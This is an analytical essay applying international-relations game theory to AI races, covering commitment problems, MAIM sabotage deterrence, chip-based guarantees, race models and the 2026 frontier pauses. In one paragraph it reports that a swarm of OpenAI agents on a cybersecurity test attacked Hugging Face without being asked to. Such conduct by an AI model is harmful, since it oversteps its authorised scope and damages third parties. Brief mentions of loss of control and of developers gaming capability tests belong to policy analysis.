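Experiments with language models can supply many more cases, though much simpler ones. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of a model choose in each round between attacking and doing nothing, and one attack ended the game. The best result for an agent was attacking a peaceful opponent, followed by shared peace, then mutual attack, and the worst was staying peaceful under attack. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of each type. The share of games that ended in war rose from 65% with two agents to 81.3% with three, and it rose for every model.

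Part of that rise is to be expected because a third agent is another possible attacker. Chupilkin's percentages imply that GPT-5 Mini fought in 75% of its two-agent games, which is what we would expect if each agent attacked half the time, independently of the other. Three such agents would end up at war 87.5% of the time. The actual figure was 95%, or 19 games out of 20, which is too close to 87.5% to be strong evidence of a change in behavior. Claude Sonnet provides better evidence. It never attacked in two-agent games, but six of its 20 three-agent games ended in war.

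The games don't test Waltz's reasons for preferring two powers. The agents couldn't arm, form alliances or leave that work to each other, and 59 of the 65 three-agent wars began in the first round, before any agent could adjust. Information also mattered more than the number of players. When Chupilkin told two agents that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, and when he let them exchange public messages, the share ending in war fell to 42.5%. He doesn't claim that states would behave the same way.

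### Power transitions

Other scholars focus less on the number of great powers than on what happens when one state overtakes another. A.F.K. Organski argued in 1958 that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes about as powerful as the dominant state. Balance-of-power theorists had usually thought such equality safe. In Robert Gilpin's 1981 account, a dominant state sets international rules to suit itself. As other economies grow faster, the rules stop matching the distribution of power, and in the past a great war has usually reset them. Graham Allison popularized the idea as the "Thucydides Trap". He counted sixteen cases in five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve ended in war.

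Allison's count depends on which rivalries he included, and other historians would choose differently. The count also doesn't explain why governments would fight when they could strike a bargain that reflects the new balance of power. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer.

### The commitment problem, with numbers

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that states fail to reach such a settlement because nobody can hold a rising state to its promises once it is stronger. Dafoe's 2020 essay mentions this commitment problem. Powell's model shows how large and fast the shift in power must be before the declining state prefers to fight.

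Suppose two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in each period, such as the revenue from a disputed territory. State A is declining, so it would win a war with probability *p* now but only *p* − Δ from the next period on. The winner keeps everything from then on, and the war costs the two states *cA* and *cB* in every period. A payoff in the next period is worth a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same payoff now. We can compare A's options by their average value per period, giving the present period a weight of 1 − δ and all later periods together a weight of δ.

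- If A fights now, it gets *p* − *cA*.
- If A waits, the most that B can give it in the present period is the whole prize, which is worth 1.
- From the next period on, B could get 1 − *p* + Δ − *cB* by fighting, so it won't settle for less. That leaves A with at most *p* − Δ + *cB*.

State A therefore fights when

*p* − *cA* > (1 − δ) + δ(*p* − Δ + *cB*).

The right-hand side is the most generous deal B can credibly offer. With *p* = 0.6, costs of 0.1 each and δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.73 − 0.9Δ. A fights if Δ is above about 0.26, meaning it expects its chance of winning to fall from 60% to below about 34%. If A cares almost as much about the future as about the present, the condition becomes Δ > *cA* + *cB*, so the shift must exceed the combined costs of war. Powell writes the cost as a fraction of the prize that war destroys, but the reasoning is the same.

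The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If Δ is 0.3 and the whole shift comes at once, B's best offer is worth 0.46 to A, less than the 0.5 A can get by fighting. If the same shift comes in three steps of 0.1, B can give up the whole prize for three periods and still prefer that to war, because it will be much stronger afterwards. A's best deal is then worth about 0.56, so the two states can keep the peace.

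Powell also warns that "commitment problem" becomes a catch-all label if its cases share only anarchy. An analyst who uses it to explain an AI race should therefore be able to say how large the shift in power is and how fast it would come. Saying that only one country can be first isn't enough, because Powell shows that states that can't divide a prize could still draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses from fighting. The difficulty is that the loser might not honor the result.

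Checking for a commitment problem and checking for a change in polarity can lead to different results. A shift of 0.3 between the same two great powers could cause a war while leaving the system bipolar. A third power that rose slowly over fifty years would change the polarity without giving anyone a reason to strike early.

### Why a fast AI lead might count

Economic growth rarely produces shifts large and fast enough to satisfy Powell's condition. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call them "exceedingly rare". New weapons are a likelier source, and Hendrycks and colleagues worry that advanced AI could become one. If AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, a small lead could grow quickly and last for years. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two nuclear precedents for acting early: Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union,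 and the American government considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. The United States held back in both cases, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so a state that expects a bad shift doesn't always attack.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out the conditions under which superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability would have to be extremely rapid, because otherwise rivals could keep pace through their own projects. Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy its enemy's cities isn't defenseless.

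Katzke and Futerman then apply these conditions to the argument that the United States should race. If superintelligence would be that powerful, China and Russia have good reason to stop an American project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid that danger only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it kept the project secret, or if the rivals thought they could win the race themselves. They doubt that a project of that size could stay secret. People who believe superintelligence would be so powerful should therefore also expect an attack, though the argument doesn't show that their belief is true.

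### Mutual sabotage as a form of deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They list increasingly aggressive steps that a worried state could take against a rival's AI project. Spies would learn about the project, and insiders or hackers might quietly corrupt its training data so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, the state could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, then bomb the data centers, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The researchers argue that a government couldn't avoid this by building underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.

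Powell's model helps explain why the threat might work. A project that would shift power sharply gives rivals a reason to attack first, so a state that expects them to notice may decide not to start. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro developed this argument for military investments in general, in a paper that Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses. They concluded that investments which rivals can fully observe don't lead to preventive war, because the threat of war deters states from making them. Suppose a state holds 0.4 of the prize now, would hold 0.7 if its AI project succeeded, and would be left with 0.3 if a rival attacked first. It will start the project unless the rival has at least a 75% chance of noticing in time to attack.

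Much therefore depends on what rivals can see, which helps to explain why Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, some of them by AI systems that would report only whether a facility was complying. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centers, just as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept the superpowers vulnerable to each other's missiles. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

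Analysts at the RAND Corporation were among those who soon questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. One weakness is that a state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, but sabotage is useful only before the rival's project succeeds. The saboteur therefore has to decide when a project has become dangerous, even though a training run for a decisive system may look much like one for a commercial product. Sabotage also tends to delay a project without ending it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on to install many more.

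Sabotage also demands less of a state than war does. This gives a worried state an alternative to war, but it also makes attacks worthwhile over shifts in power too small to justify a war. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might gamble that it could keep a limited strike from escalating, and that the rival could be wrong.

### Building the promise into the chips

If the problem is that a rising state can't make a believable promise, hardware might make its promises credible. In *Part III* of their report on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips that could prove what the chips had been used for, or block certain uses.

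A leading state could make two kinds of promise. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead in AI. A sovereignty guarantee would let the leader pull ahead but bar it from building anything that threatened other states, especially their nuclear deterrents. Leading states would prefer the sovereignty guarantee, since it restricts them less. A lagging state has reason to distrust it, because by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, that state might be too weak to object. This commitment problem gives lagging states a reason to demand a balance-of-power guarantee while they still have leverage.

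Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to provide one, and most have an obvious gap:

| Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Cap the computing power, data or size used to train a model | Better algorithms get more out of the same inputs |
| Cap the total computing power in each country's data centers | Doesn't stop progress in algorithms |
| Cap what models can do, as measured by tests | Developers may cheat the tests |
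| Share leading models with other states | Hard to automate without a trusted third party |
| Let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing | Rivals could abuse it |
| Develop frontier AI only in a joint international project | A large political demand |

Disabling chips remotely would work much like MAIM, but without bombs, and Aarne and Petrie also make this comparison. They call both kinds of guarantee radical and speculative. The chips would have to be secure against the intelligence agencies of the countries that use them, which is much harder than protecting a commercial product. A state that found a hidden flaw could also escape the rules while everyone else remained bound by them, causing the kind of sudden shift in power that the system was meant to prevent.

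### Invention or diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies change the ranking of states mainly through diffusion, meaning how widely a country's firms and workers adopt them. Most arguments about a fast AI lead assume instead that the country that invents the best system gains the most power. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy, partly because it spread new machinery through many industries and trained enough mechanical engineers to use it. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but the United States was better at putting computers to use across its economy.

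Suppose one country invents the best AI models, which raise output by 20% wherever people use them well, but uses them in only a fifth of its economy. Its total output rises by 4%. If a second country's weaker models raise output by 15% but it uses them in three-fifths of its economy, its total output rises by 9%.

Ding and Dafoe made a related argument about armed forces in a 2023 article on electricity. Electricity took decades to transform militaries, and it most helped countries with a broad industrial base. If AI follows that pattern, rivals will have years to adapt and bargain, and Powell's condition is unlikely to hold. The pattern could fail if a few AI systems could find submarines or disable a power grid without any change in the rest of the economy. AI, unlike electricity, could also do research to improve itself. The disagreement is therefore about whether an AI lead can become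 a military advantage without first spreading through the economy, and history doesn't settle that.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, anticipated much of this. He compared AI to the combustion engine and electricity and argued that how organizations use an invention matters more than the invention itself. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and changed naval warfare. Horowitz thought that if civilian AI drove military uses, they would spread quickly and first movers would gain little. If military uses needed specialized research or very expensive computing, the strongest states could pull further ahead. He was writing before chatbots, about narrow systems that do one task, but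 frontier models now fit both cases because they are commercial products and extremely expensive to train.

### Choosing what to measure

Whether AI seems to have changed the distribution of power can depend on the measure used. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated, using an index that combines many benchmarks, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It had earlier estimated the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about three months. By this measure there are two leading AI powers, and other countries can run models nearly as good if they have the chips.

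Measuring computing power gives a different result. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on the number of its AI chips as well as the quality of its models, because more chips can run more copies of a model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had cataloged, and China about 15%. The catalog covered only a minority of the world's clusters, and it listed them by the country where they were located, which is not always the country that controls them. An American company's data center in the Gulf counts toward the host country's share, although the host may have little control over its use.

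The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in time stays constant. If the capability that matters doubles every year, a country seven months behind has about two-thirds of the leader's capability. If it doubles every four months, a country with the same lag has less than a third. A measure of adoption might reverse the ranking, as in the example of the two economies.

None of these figures measures polarity directly, because Waltz ranked states by all their capabilities together, including population, territory, resources, economic and military strength, and political competence. Suppose two countries are equal in everything except AI, where one leads by five to one. If AI makes up a tenth of national power, the leader has about 53% of their combined power and the other 47%, so both are still great powers. If AI makes up half, the split is about 67 to 33. Whether the weaker country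 would still count as a great power depends on the threshold, which Waltz left to common sense.

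## Checking for a change in payoffs

An analyst who blames an AI harm on incentives is describing a game, and the easiest way to check the claim is to write the game out. For example, if the claim is that AI developers cut corners because they are racing, the players are two developers who can each be careful or fast. Each of the four combinations gives each developer a payoff. The analyst then has to say which of those payoffs AI changed. If she can't, incentives may still explain the harm, but AI didn't create them.

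In the prisoner's dilemma from the bank example, each developer gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are fast. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and its careful rival gets 0. Now suppose being fast alone is worth only 2, perhaps because rushed models fail in public and customers leave. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 3*p* on average and being fast is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Being careful is better when *p* is above one half.

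Game theorists call this second pattern a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one could leave and catch a hare. The game has two equilibria, one in which both developers are careful and one in which both are fast. Which one comes about depends on what each expects the other to do.

AI would turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma if it raised the reward for rushing alone from 2 to 4, above the 3 that each developer gets when both are careful. That could happen if an early model helped its developer build the next one, so that a month's lead grew into a year's. If the reward had already been 4 and AI raised it to 5, AI would only have strengthened an existing temptation to rush.

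A third pattern, which game theorists call chicken, appears if the careful developer still gets 2 when its rival is fast, for instance because some customers pay extra for a safer product. Each developer wants to be the fast one, but if its rival is going to be fast anyway, it does better by being careful.

| Game | Both careful | Fast alone | Careful alone | Both fast | When care pays better in a single round |
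|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Never |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | If the rival is more likely than not to be careful |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | If the rival is more likely than not to be fast |

### Playing more than once

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit for tat, one of the simplest programs, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won again after Axelrod published the results and held a second, larger tournament. He concluded that selfish players can sustain cooperation without an authority over them, provided they expect to meet again.

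In the developers' prisoner's dilemma, suppose that each developer stays careful until the other is fast, and is fast from then on. A developer that becomes fast first gains 1 in the current round (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If δ is the weight it puts on the next round compared with this one, all later rounds together have a weight of δ/(1 − δ), so staying careful is better when δ is above one third, which requires modest patience. If being fast while the other is careful is worth 10 instead of 4, δ has to be above 7/9. If it is still worth 4 but the rival takes two rounds to notice the change, the threshold rises from one third to about 0.58.

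An AI race could weaken this kind of cooperation in all these ways. The prize may be very large, outsiders may be slow to notice a secret training run, and the first developer to reach superintelligence might end the game, in which case δ is close to zero. Tit for tat also works badly when players make mistakes. If one developer wrongly believes that its rival has skipped its safety tests and skips its own in reply, the two can keep retaliating even though the rival did run its tests.

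### Are payoffs structure, or agency written as numbers?

In 1988 Joseph Grieco argued that Axelrod's kind of analysis makes cooperation look too easy, because states also care whether others gain more than they do. He subtracted from each state's payoff *k* times the other state's lead, so a state that is ahead gains by the same formula. In the stag hunt, a developer that is fast alone gets 2 while its rival gets 0, so its payoff becomes 2 + 2*k*. If *k* is above one half, that is more than the 3 it gets when both cooperate, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma even though the material payoffs have not changed.

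Robert Powell replied in 1991 that we need not assume states care about relative gains for their own sake. A state may want only to be as well off as possible, and still worry about a gap if the other side could later use it against them. In his model, cooperation breaks down when a state would lose little enough by fighting that it could use its gains to attack. When fighting would lose it too much, the same states with the same aims cooperate. In the developers' game, suppose that the developer in the lead can take a further amount *g* from the loser in the next round. Being fast alone is then worth 2 + *g*, which exceeds 3 if *g* is above 1.

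Grieco's and Powell's accounts can produce the same payoff numbers, but they differ about what would change them. Grieco attributes the numbers to how much a state minds falling behind, which he expected to vary with circumstances and to be greater between rivals than between allies. Powell places the cause more squarely in the situation than Grieco does, attributing the numbers to what a lead allows the state that has it to do. On his account, a change in the cost of war could restore cooperation between governments that dislike each other as much as ever.

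Payoffs are only partly structure, because a payoff combines what happens to a player with how much the player cares about it. If any developer that lost the race would lose a third of its customers, that loss is a fact about the market, but how much the founders mind it depends on the founders. Reporting both as a single number mixes structure with agency.

Many game theorists define payoffs so broadly that they include everything a player cares about. Under that definition, if a developer stays careful when haste would earn it more money, its payoffs must have included something besides money, and nothing it does could contradict the theory. An analyst who infers a developer's payoffs from its haste can't then use them to explain that haste. She needs separate evidence about the payoffs, such as revenue, market share, or what happened to companies that waited.

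She can also imagine a different developer in the same position, as in the comparisons Fearon's standards require. The payoffs that would stay about the same are structural, and those that would change belong to the actor.

It is harder to say whether beliefs count as structure. In the stag hunt, both developers may move fast only because each expects the other to. Similarly, a solvent bank can fail because its depositors expect each other to withdraw their money. No single depositor can stop the run by changing her mind, so it passes the single-actor test, even though only expectations drive it. Both cases are structural if shared expectations count as structure, but the remedy is then reassurance, and changing the material rewards may be unnecessary.

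### Race models

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote the best-known early model of an AI race in 2013. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its system doesn't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity.

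If two teams can see each other's capability, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), it chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, it chooses 0.6, because the other team will accept less danger to win. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous by shrinking the average lead. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams but a tenth with nine. The lead and the number of teams are features of the situation, while enmity is an attitude, so the model combines structure with agency. A treaty that reduced enmity and changed nothing else would make the race safer.

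Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, and not a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

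The numbers are illustrative, but the argument depends on racing alone being worth much less than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman defend this by citing the dangers of war, of losing control of the system, and of a few people at home gaining too much power. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that a country gains a decisive advantage only if somebody remains in control of its leading AI systems, and that the rapid self-improvement that might produce such a lead also makes losing control more likely.

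A government might accept all this and still race. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse the decision without changing what the government values.

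*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the much less hopeful conclusion that the size of a catastrophe may not deter anyone if everyone would suffer from it equally. Suppose the winner of a race gets 4, and its release has a 50% chance of being followed by a disaster in which every player loses 6. A developer that expects its rival to release anyway gets 4 − 3 = 1 by going first and 0 − 3 = −3 by waiting. If each player would lose 60 instead, the two figures are −26 and −30. The difference is 4 in both cases, because the developer's expected loss from the disaster is the same whether it goes first or waits.

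The two papers differ on whether holding back would prevent the disaster. If nobody released a system when this developer waited, waiting would be worth 0 and going first would be far worse, at −26. Katzke and Futerman think states can reach that position through verification, while in the preemption model the rival is always about to move. The preemption paper also proposes making winners share the prize. In the simple example, the reason to go first disappears if the winner hands over half.

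The cancellation also assumes that the danger is the same whoever wins. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 50% chance. If a disaster is worth −60, going first is worth −20 and waiting is worth −30. The advantage of going first has grown from 4 to 10, so a developer that considers itself the more careful one has a stronger reason to hurry as the stakes rise. If both developers believe this, both will race, though at least one of them is wrong.

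In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the outcome depends on how much the players think they stand to win or lose. The paper models a frontrunner and a laggard, each choosing between a moratorium and a race. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence is *C*, which may be greater than 1. To simplify, suppose each side has an even chance of winning if both pause, and that racing against a paused rival raises that chance to 80% but brings a 15% chance of losing control. If *C* is 0.5, racing is better once *W* is above about 0.68. If *C* is 2, pausing is better however large *W* is.

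*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, appears to describe the same model and applies it to world politics. One of the model's four outcomes is "Subversion", in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The article reports that Subversion ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and that restricting the laggard's chips does not end it. It also argues that President Trump's remark "Whoever wins AI, wins" amounts to setting *W* at its maximum. Both points are about beliefs, so two governments with identical laboratories could be in different games because one of them takes the loss of control more seriously.

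The article also argues that compliance would be harder to check than Katzke and Futerman expect. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need enormous data centers, though they concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites. But the article argues that a data center used to train an AI's successor looks the same from outside as one used to answer questions about recipes. Similarly, in 1963 the nuclear powers banned the tests they could detect from a distance but not underground tests. If the article is right, governments may find it easy to limit the building of data centers but very hard to limit what happens inside them.

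### The pauses of 2026

AI developers' conduct in 2026 is relevant to two claims that writers often conflate. The first is that a company is worse off if it alone chooses caution. The second, the single-actor claim, is that one company's caution would leave the risk about the same.

Anthropic's revised scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable, supports the first. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. By June, Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did the same, a promise that Tech Trenches dismissed as one the company would never have to keep. That criticism is fair if the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would gain by breaking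 the agreement. In a stag hunt, the offer could help by assuring rivals that their caution won't be wasted. Katzke and Futerman mention conditional commitments as one way to build such confidence, but they think no realistic commitment between states would be strong enough when survival is at stake, and they rely on verification instead.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, points the same way. It describes the company's September pause as having had a real competitive cost, says that companies make safety decisions without knowing what standards their rivals apply, and asks for shared standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. A company has reason to exaggerate what its caution cost. But uncertainty about rivals' standards is what would keep players in a stag hunt from cooperating, while in a single-round prisoner's dilemma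 it wouldn't matter, because each player does better by rushing, whatever the others do.

The pauses count against the strongest form of the claim, that no developer can slow down unless others do too. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" although no formal agreement existed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on September 12.

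Endorsements commit the endorsers to little, though, and the essay that prompted them promised little slowing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to one step on its own, giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. He left limits on the rate of progress to coordination among companies and governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that allowing outside scrutiny is different from slowing down, and that any real slowing always depended on someone else, including the American government, which would have to grant an antitrust exemption.

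By November, Anthropic had gone further by announcing a six-week delay to its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and says that no safety incident prompted it. The timing fits a stag hunt, in which OpenAI's September pause would have made caution look less foolish, but it would also fit if Anthropic had simply found its security inadequate.

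Either way, any harm to Anthropic is hard to see. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released new models in September and November as the delay was taking shape, and that its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the decision. Amodei wrote in October that by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If so, caution has hurt Anthropic, but much less than the payoff of 0 in the prisoner's dilemma would suggest.

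Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a reason why caution might benefit a company. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The hiring advantage raises the payoff for being careful alone and can turn the prisoner's dilemma into chicken. He admits that commercial pressure toward a race to the bottom is very real, and that a leading company also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, puts more weight on the acceleration, arguing that Anthropic's strategy also induces others to race to superintelligence. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, so it can't show which effect is larger.

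Whether the single-actor claim holds depends on how long a pause lasts. Suppose the leading developer stops for six weeks while its nearest rival, ten weeks behind, carries on at the same speed. The frontier then arrives six weeks late because of one actor's choice. If the leader stops for a year, the rival overtakes it after ten weeks, so the frontier is only ten weeks late. By this reckoning, the short pauses of 2026 are poor evidence that one developer can't affect the pace or that one could achieve a long slowdown. The gap between countries similarly limits a joint American pause. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so such a pause could delay the frontier by about a year at most.

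Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, builds on this limit. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would have the United States pause its AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and resume slowly if China seemed determined to race regardless. Pausing first makes sense if the two countries are in a stag hunt, because it makes China think the United States is more likely to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would gain by racing whatever it expected the United States to do, and the pause would only use up the American lead.

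In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents working on a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei warned in September against dismissing this as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This supports the single-actor claim, because more careful conduct at OpenAI wouldn't have prevented the incidents elsewhere, but it doesn't show that payoffs were the cause. According to Infobae, Amodei partly blamed Anthropic's incidents on imperfect filtering of broken training environments, and developers that use similar methods could make the same mistake without racing each other. To attribute the incidents to competition, an analyst would need evidence that the companies knew of the fault and left it in place to save time.

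*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for government guardrails on November 30. We would expect such a request from developers in a prisoner's dilemma, who would each accept a limit that bound the other, but also from established companies that wanted to burden smaller rivals with rules. The details of the proposals are better evidence. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic makes itself wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build the next one, and wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic chose a much shorter wait for itself than it would accept if its rivals had to wait too, which fits a company that loses little from a short wait on its own but much from a long one.

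## Estimating the offense-defense balance

Analysts who blame payoffs for an arms race or a war often mean the reward for attacking. That reward depends on the offense-defense balance, which is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of defending successfully. If AI makes attacking cheaper, states have more reason to strike and to fear their neighbors, even if no state's aims have changed. The danger would then be structural in the game-theoretic sense. But scholars have argued for decades about how to estimate the balance, and some doubt that anyone can.

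### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, begins with states that want only to be safe. A state that feels insecure buys weapons. Its neighbors can't be sure what the weapons are for, so they feel less safe and buy weapons too. The political scientist John Herz had named this problem the security dilemma around 1950. Jervis argues that its severity depends on two variables.

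The offense-defense balance is whether attack or defense has the advantage. Suppose a country faces a neighbor with 100 units of forces, and half a unit of defense is enough to offset each unit of attack. The country then needs 50 units to be safe. The neighbor needs only 25 to be safe from those 50, so both can feel secure without spending more. If it takes 1.5 units to offset each unit of attack, the country needs 150, the neighbor then needs 225, and no level of spending makes both of them safe.

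The other variable is whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. In the arithmetic above, any force a country keeps for its defense could also invade. A fortress can't invade, so a neighbor that sees only fortresses has no reason to respond.

| | Defensive forces look like offensive ones | Defensive forces look different |
|---|---|---|
| Attack has the advantage | Most dangerous: states that want only safety arm as aggressors would | Defense is expensive, but an aggressor gives itself away by what it buys |
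| Defense has the advantage | States still alarm each other, but can be safe at the same time | Safest |

A defensive advantage also reduces the harm from trusting a neighbor that turns out to be hostile, which makes cooperation easier in a stag hunt. As Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) points out, the severity of the security dilemma can change while anarchy stays the same, so the balance can help explain why a danger grew in a particular decade.

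It is less clear that states can use the second variable to prove their good intentions. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery 2006) argues that when defense has the advantage, all states adopt defensive forces, so having them proves little. A peaceful state must then make large concessions to show its motives. Montgomery concludes that states can show their motives without endangering themselves only if offensive and defensive forces look different and neither attack nor defense has the advantage. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden 2021) explains that offensive realists, who expect states to seek as much power as they can, consider such signals hopeless because aggressors have reason to hide their plans.

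### A ratio of costs

Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If the defender has spent $1 million and the attacker would need to spend $3 million to win, the balance is 3 to 1. A higher ratio favors the defender. They assume both sides use their forces as well as they can, so a badly led army doesn't count as evidence about the balance.

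The definition leaves open whether the balance is part of the structure of international politics. Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* (1999) that it is. He separates the "gross" structure of power, which is how total capabilities are spread among states, from the "fine-grained" structure, which is how particular kinds of power are spread. Fine-grained structure includes the power to attack and the power to defend, counted separately, and likewise the power to strike first and the power to retaliate. It also includes whether a state is rising or declining. Two countries could have equal armies in both 1900 and 1940 but face very different dangers if the armies of 1900 were best at holding trenches and those of 1940 at breaking through them. Van Evera thinks gross structure explains little about war and fine-grained structure much more. Governments can also change fine-grained structure through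 their military policies, whereas they can do little about the number of great powers.

Waltz would leave the balance out of structure, as he did nuclear weapons, because he treated weapons as attributes of the states that own them. Van Evera calls the balance structural, and part of their disagreement is about how many states the estimate covers. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) distinguish the balance between two particular countries, such as England and France, from the balance for a typical pair of countries in a system. The balance for a typical pair isn't a fact about any one state, so Van Evera has a reasonable case for calling it structural. The balance between England and France depends on the English Channel and on what each navy has bought, so it is much closer to what Waltz meant by an attribute.

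### Can anyone measure it?

Jack Levy objected in 1984 that writers used the offense-defense balance to mean different things, including how easy it is to take territory, what kinds of weapons armies have, and how much a state gains by striking first. Historians using different meanings classified the same period differently, and Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to support a theory. Some writers also inferred the balance from who won, so they couldn't then use it to explain the victory. Glaser and Kaufmann replied by fixing a definition and arguing that governments can measure the balance with the methods military planners already use to predict the result of a campaign. Their reply addresses the vagueness better than the problem of measurement, since planners are often wrong.

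Keir Lieber objected, in a 2005 book on railways, artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons, that leaders' decisions about war seldom followed the balance that theorists assigned to their period. Van Evera accepts much of the premise. He thinks that conditions such as easy conquest are rare in the modern world, but that leaders often believe they exist and act accordingly. His main example is 1914, when European governments expected quick victories and found that attackers suffered extremely heavy losses against machine guns and barbed wire. Lieber later argued that German planners had expected a long war and chose to fight anyway, so even this case is disputed.

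If leaders' beliefs cause the wars, as Van Evera argues, the actual balance explains much less. An analyst who says that AI favors attack should therefore decide whether she means that AI has made attacks cheaper or that governments think it has. Better information could remove the danger only in the second case.

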